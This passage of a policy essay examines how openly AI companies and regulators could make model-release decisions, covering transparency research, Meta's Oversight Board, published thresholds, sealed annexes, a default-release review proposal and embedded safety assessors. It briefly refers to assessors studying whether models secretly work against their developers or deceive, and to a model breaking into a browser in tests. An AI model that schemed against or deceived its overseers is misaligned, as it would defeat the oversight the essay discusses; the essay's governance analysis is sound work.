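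Openness also exposes choices that people dislike thinking about. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, De Fine Licht concludes from five experiments that openness can make people less accepting of a decision, especially one involving life and death. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) compared decisions about leisure with decisions about traffic safety and found that openness had different effects in the two areas. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) concluded that some openness was better than none, but that full openness might not increase trust when officials were trading safety against something else.

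Release decisions involve trades of that sort. A board might accept a small chance that criminals will use a model to attack a hospital because the model will help many more hospitals find flaws in their software. Even people who agree with the choice might dislike hearing someone put a number on the deaths.

An AI company could explain its reasoning clearly and still fail to persuade people. *Can Transparency Foster More Understanding and Compliant Citizens?* found that people who understood a policy better were more willing to comply with it if it concerned routine matters, such as quality of life, but not if it concerned safety and security.

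People may also feel worse if they can see a decision but can't affect it. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which giving people a say but little influence produced more negative reactions than giving them no say. Metzen, in *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency*, distinguishes between only disclosing information and also giving people ways to criticize it, and argues that either can backfire. A livestream of a safety board that didn't have to answer objections could easily leave viewers feeling powerless.

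Finally, people who already distrust a decision-maker tend to find confirmation of their distrust in whatever they see. Before the experiment began, between 63% and 70% of the Dutch participants trusted each regulator to do its job well. AI companies in the United States start with much less trust. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many lacked confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey came before the Hugging Face break-in and the government's undisclosed review of models, so opinion may have changed. Its questions were also about AI in general, which for most people means much more than how a company decides to launch a model.

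### When trust ought to fall

A fall in trust can be a sign that openness is working. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that when openness reveals corruption or other misconduct, the resulting loss of acceptance may be highly valuable. For example, people should trust a safety board less if open proceedings show that it was negligent.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what to expect if people draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that a safety board is competent. They believe competent boards have orderly discussions 80% of the time and incompetent ones 30% of the time. After watching one meeting, they would conclude:

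P(competent, given an orderly meeting) = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80

P(competent, given a messy meeting) = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

If the people watching are right about how boards behave, 60% of meetings will be orderly. Average trust after watching is then 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60, the same as before. Openness has moved trust toward the boards that probably deserve it, but a survey that reported only the average would not show this.

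Now suppose outsiders are wrong about competent boards, whose discussions are orderly only half the time because their members challenge one another. Outsiders would see an orderly meeting 42% of the time, and average trust would fall to 0.42 × 0.80 + 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.51. The boards are no worse, but the public trusts them less because it mistakes argument for incompetence. This loss of trust is a real drawback of open meetings. Publishing reasons instead would avoid much of it but would also hide some of the incompetence.

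The experiment on cues points to the opposite mistake. If calling a process open increases acceptance more than actually opening it, a company can gain trust it hasn't earned. It could publish a long system card, call its process transparent and leave out an objection that nearly stopped the launch.

Who controls the information therefore matters. De Fine Licht and Naurin distinguish material that decision-makers release themselves from material that comes from reporters, whistleblowers and other third parties. Decision-makers can tidy up what they release. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research that found a free press more effective against corruption than governments' own disclosures. Few people could check the evidence about a release decision themselves, so it may be right to rely on an outside assessor's statement about the decision, but only if the assessor has seen the records and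 can report bad news.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried something close to private deliberation with published reasons. In 2020 its Oversight Board began reviewing the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The members include legal scholars, journalists and a former prime minister. Meta pays for the board through a trust and can't dismiss members for rulings it dislikes, so they have more protection than OpenAI's safety advisers.

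The board invites public comments on its main cases, deliberates in private and publishes its decisions with reasons. It has issued more than 200. If members disagree, the decision usually describes the minority's view without naming who held it. Meta must obey a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond to the board's broader recommendations but can reject them.

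There is little direct evidence on whether the board has made users trust Meta more. Some indirect evidence comes from *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022), an experiment that showed US Facebook users a series of decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. Users saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of ordinary users, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. An AI company with a respected safety board should therefore still expect people who oppose a launch to call it illegitimate.

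The evidence that the board has changed Meta's conduct is stronger. In May 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta, then called Facebook, had made the suspension indefinite, a penalty its rules did not include. The next month the company set the suspension at two years and published rules for similar cases. By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of its recommendations. That figure includes promises as well as finished work, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway.

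The Trump case also showed how much the board depends on what Meta tells it. The board had asked about cross-check, a program that gave prominent users' posts extra review, and Meta said it affected only a small number of decisions. A whistleblower's documents later showed the program covered millions of accounts. The board then said Meta had not been "fully forthcoming." The board's published reasons in the case were detailed and sincere, but readers could not have learned from them what Meta had left out.

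Meta has also made some of its largest decisions without the board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticized the company for acting hastily and departing from its regular procedure, but the new rules were already in force. Launching a frontier model is more like that policy change than a dispute over one post. It affects many people at once, and a ruling three months later can't undo an attack the model has already helped someone carry out.

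## How a partly open release decision could work

A company or government that opened only one part of a release decision could still leave out something important, as Meta did when it answered its Oversight Board. There are at least seven ways to open part of a decision, and they work better together because people can evade any one of them when it is used alone.

### Seven tools

| Tool | Harm it prevents | Main cost | How to evade it |
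|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds published in advance | Moving the standard after seeing the results | Someone must pick a number before knowing whether it is the right one | Use vague wording, or choose tests the model will pass |
| A fixed set of possible outcomes | Informal pressure and open-ended delay | Less room for an unusual solution | Attach conditions that amount to a different outcome |
| Written reasons | Arbitrary decisions | Staff time, and material for lawsuits | Decide on other grounds and write the reasons later |
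| Vote counts and unsigned dissents | False unanimity | Readers may guess who dissented | Settle differences beforehand and vote together |
| A sealed annex for authorized readers | Claims of security that nobody can check | Every reader is another possible leak | Seal whatever is embarrassing |
| A transcript released after a lag | Published reasons that don't match the discussion | Less frank discussion | Talk by phone before the meeting |
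| An outside observer in the room | The same mismatch, caught at once | Members may be guarded | Choose a friendly observer, or meet elsewhere |

A dispute over OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows why thresholds should be public before testing starts. In 2025, before releasing the model for anyone to download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of whether a criminal could retrain it to be dangerous. METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, the lower of OpenAI's two danger levels. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI may have kept to its thresholds, but no outsider would have noticed if it had changed them.

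Good thresholds are hard to set. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus on its risks to form. METR suggests that companies could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before testing a model against it.

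An unsigned dissent protects its writer only if several people could have written it. On a board of five, readers would know that a page about flaws in the sabotage tests came from the member who runs them. A secretary could instead summarize every serious objection in the same style, including objections from members who voted with the majority.

The sealed annex needs a public list of its contents, with the reason for sealing each item and its expected release date. Only a few people should be able to read the annex. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten readers and about 39% with 50.

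Either a transcript released after a delay or an observer at the meeting makes it possible to check the published reasons against the actual discussion. Judging by the Fed's experience, an observer would probably discourage frank discussion less than a transcript would, but the observer must be free to tell the public if the published reasons left out a serious objection.

### A deadline with release as the default

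In August 2026, De Mooy proposed a set of rules for the undisclosed federal review. She accepts that the government can reasonably examine powerful models before release, but objects that officials can currently do so on whatever terms they like.

Under her rules, the review would have a maximum length, and the company could release the model if time ran out. Officials would have to choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. They would explain each decision in writing, citing published standards. A developer that disagreed would get an account of the evidence, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to another part of government.

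Officials would publish yearly statistics on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and would promptly notify the public whenever a review led to a restriction. If they failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the program unless lawmakers renewed it.

Release by default stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, and it forces them to explain any delay.

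The obvious objection is that a deadline can pass before anyone knows whether the model is safe. Suppose that on day 30 reviewers see a 5% chance that the safeguards have a flaw that would lead to $20 billion of damage. Two more weeks of testing would find such a flaw 80% of the time, and the delay would cost the company and its customers $300 million. On average, the extra tests would prevent:

0.05 × 0.8 × $20 billion = $800 million

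The reviewers should wait, although the model is probably safe. If the chance of a flaw were only 1%, the tests would prevent $160 million of damage on average, and releasing the model without waiting would be better. De Mooy's rules allow for both cases, because officials can choose a fixed delay before the deadline. But officials could miss the deadline, or they could lack the legal power to impose the delay and have to rely on the developer's consent.

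A longer review doesn't always settle the matter either. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the answer depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain results. Officials who had to decide based on that evidence would need a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a rule for time.

Default release could also reward a developer for handing over evidence late. US merger law deals with a similar problem. Companies planning a large merger normally have to wait 30 days, and if officials ask for more information, the companies must supply it and then usually wait another 30. After that, officials have to go to court to stop the merger. An AI review could likewise pause its deadline while the developer owed evidence, but not while officials read what they had.

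The default matters less when a company can switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June. But a hacker who had used the model on its first day would still keep whatever they had stolen. For a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, limited deployment would be a safer default than full release. If the deadline passed without a decision, organizations that defend networks could start using the model while everyone else waited.

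De Mooy's appeal protects developers from an unjustified restriction but gives a hospital no way to challenge an unjustified release.

### Thirty days with a dangerous model

Suppose Congress has created a five-member panel with the power to delay a model's release, and a company submits a model that broke into a well-protected browser in the company's own tests. The company will run the model on its own computers, so it can withdraw the model later.

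| Time | What the public gets | What only authorized readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Notice of the review, the type of risk, the threshold, the deadline and the five possible outcomes | The model, the full safety case and the company's test results |
| Day 14 | A redacted safety case and a separate summary by an outside assessor | The assessor's full report |
| Day 16 | A half-day hearing | A closed session on working attacks |
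| Days 17 to 29 | Nothing | The panel's discussion, with an observer present |
| Day 30 | The outcome, reasons, vote count, objections and a list of sealed items | The sealed annex |
| One year later | A detailed record of the discussion | Anything that would still help an attacker |

Rivals learn from the notice on day 1 that a launch may be a month away. OpenAI revealed about as much when it warned the public about Astra in August. The panel could leave out the company's name, but so few companies build such models that reporters would probably identify it.

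Government testers, the outside assessor and the panel see the test results. The people who maintain the browser also need to see the flaws to fix them, and fixing them can take longer than the review. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with software maintainers and security firms on critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), OpenAI later drew on that case for a five-stage disclosure plan in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that word of the PHP flaws leaked early. The panel should therefore expect some flaws to remain unpatched on day 30 and keep them sealed until the fixes are out.

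The hearing falls on day 16 because US advisory committees normally must give 15 days' notice. It focuses on questions where outsiders know something the company doesn't. A hospital's head of security can say how many weeks her staff need to install an urgent fix, which affects how long network defenders should have the model before everyone else. Independent researchers can ask how the company chose the requests in its jailbreak tests. Participants can discuss both subjects without describing a working attack.

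On day 18, the researcher who had six strange test runs speaks to the panel in private. The company repeats her test and traces four of the runs to a fault in its software, but nobody can explain the other two. On day 29, the panel members vote simultaneously, four to one, to let network defenders use the model for 60 days before a general release. The next day, the panel publishes its reasons, in which it mentions the two unexplained runs and states what result would stop the general release. It also publishes the dissenter's view that the company should first find out what happened in those runs.

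A record published a year later shows how the panel reached this point. It sets out each argument without saying who made it, because newer Fed members asked far fewer questions once they expected published transcripts to name them. By then outsiders know whether the 60 days were long enough, and they can compare the panel's expectations with what happened. The company will probably have replaced the model, but the panel will still be making similar decisions about later models.

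### Assessors inside OpenAI

A company can admit a few specialists rather than the public and let them report what they find. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on September 12, 2026.

Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for such work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI invites assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether staff followed the case's conditions. The principles also give a company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them, and let the company ask for redactions.

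OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers | Whether training encourages this and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
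| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified in these accounts |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation | A report on released models only, with redactions |

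Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can complain to executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go straight to the committee. No one outside OpenAI settles these disputes. But the committee also gets Transluce's full report, which serves as a sealed annex, and OpenAI has said the committee can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns.

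The program still falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

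The rules on conversations could silence the researcher with six strange test runs. If she contacts Apollo without OpenAI's approval, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance with her. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but readers would learn only that something was left out.

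Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal, and Apollo has already used it. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users, but if its eventual report is inconclusive, readers will know why.

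None of the assessors' published assignments includes watching the Safety Advisory Group or OpenAI's executives decide on a release. Apollo Research has a good reason to study models before they are finished. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. But outsiders who study only training can't say whether the stated reasons for a launch were the real ones.

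### What companies have asked METR to change

Earlier assessors worked under stricter terms. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required them to get written approval before publishing anything. METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both state at the start that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

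The changes METR has disclosed were mostly small. From its GPT-5 report, METR removed some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato, who worked on the report, said that none of these cuts affected its conclusions or tone. He thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public report that nobody intended as formal oversight.

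The edit to METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is more troubling. METR had made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. When METR discussed OpenAI's response to its request for clear danger thresholds, it mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI treats drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the mention. METR did so and says its conclusions stayed the same. But an open record would reveal those differences, which concerned the standard for calling a model dangerous. Readers know about the deletion only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

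METR also tried a fuller version of the sealed annex for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, asked the company which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote one public report. This arrangement lets competent readers see sensitive evidence, but each company still decides which of its private facts the public may learn.

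METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. An unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission for future assessments, so it may hesitate to embarrass the company. A law guaranteeing access would remove that reason to hesitate.

### Auditors by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out part of the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

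An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own rules, while an assessor such as METR tests the models. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's advisory group met before a launch, saw the Safeguards Report and recorded its objections. This check would be useful even if the auditor knew little about AI. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard.

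AI auditors will also depend on the companies they check. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, which collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Congress then restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit and set up a board to inspect them. AI auditors will need similar rules, and the public will need to see at least the auditors' conclusions.

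### A company board and a regulator

A company could adopt most of these tools without a law. OpenAI could publish its thresholds before it tests its next model, count the advisory group's votes, and let an assessor sit in on the meeting. It would be more reluctant to release a delayed transcript, for fear of lawsuits, but a detailed summary without names would carry less risk.

A regulator is better placed than the company to hold hearings because it has no product to sell, it can apply one standard to every developer, and a court can review what it does. It can give the sealed annex to congressional committees or an inspector general, whom the company didn't choose. But a regulator may be tempted to play favorites or keep too much secret, so it needs to publish its criteria for early access and allow appeals.

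A regulator may delay a decision, so it also needs a deadline. A company that earns money from a launch is more likely to rush, so its board needs a minimum period between getting the final test results and voting. If the board reaches no decision, the model's release status should not change, even if the regulator's failure to decide would allow a release.

### Opening up alone

If only one company opened its deliberations, it would give its rivals information and get none in return. It might also look more dangerous than they do, because its published record would contain frank worries about its model, while a competitor with more serious worries could keep them private and say that its own model was safe.

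Competition can also push companies toward openness. Suppose customers would rate three companies' safety practices at 90, 60 and 30 out of 100 if they could see them. Customers who know only the average rate all three at 60. The safest company gains 30 points by opening its records. Customers then assume that the other two average 45, so the middle company gains 15 points by opening its records too, and only the worst company has nothing to gain.

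But if the lawsuits and lost secrets from opening up hurt a company as much as losing 20 points would, the middle company stays closed and the chain stops after one company. The chain also depends on customers who understand the records and hold silence against a company. A bank choosing a model for its security team might do so, but most people who use a chatbot won't.

Events in the autumn of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Anthropic promised evaluators deep access, and OpenAI soon promised the same, but the access it granted in November was much narrower. A company can easily copy a pledge, but letting outsiders read its internal messages could do it serious harm. A common deadline, like the one for auditors, makes each company less afraid of going first. However, it doesn't bind developers outside the agreement, including the Chinese companies whose models compete with the ones under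 review.
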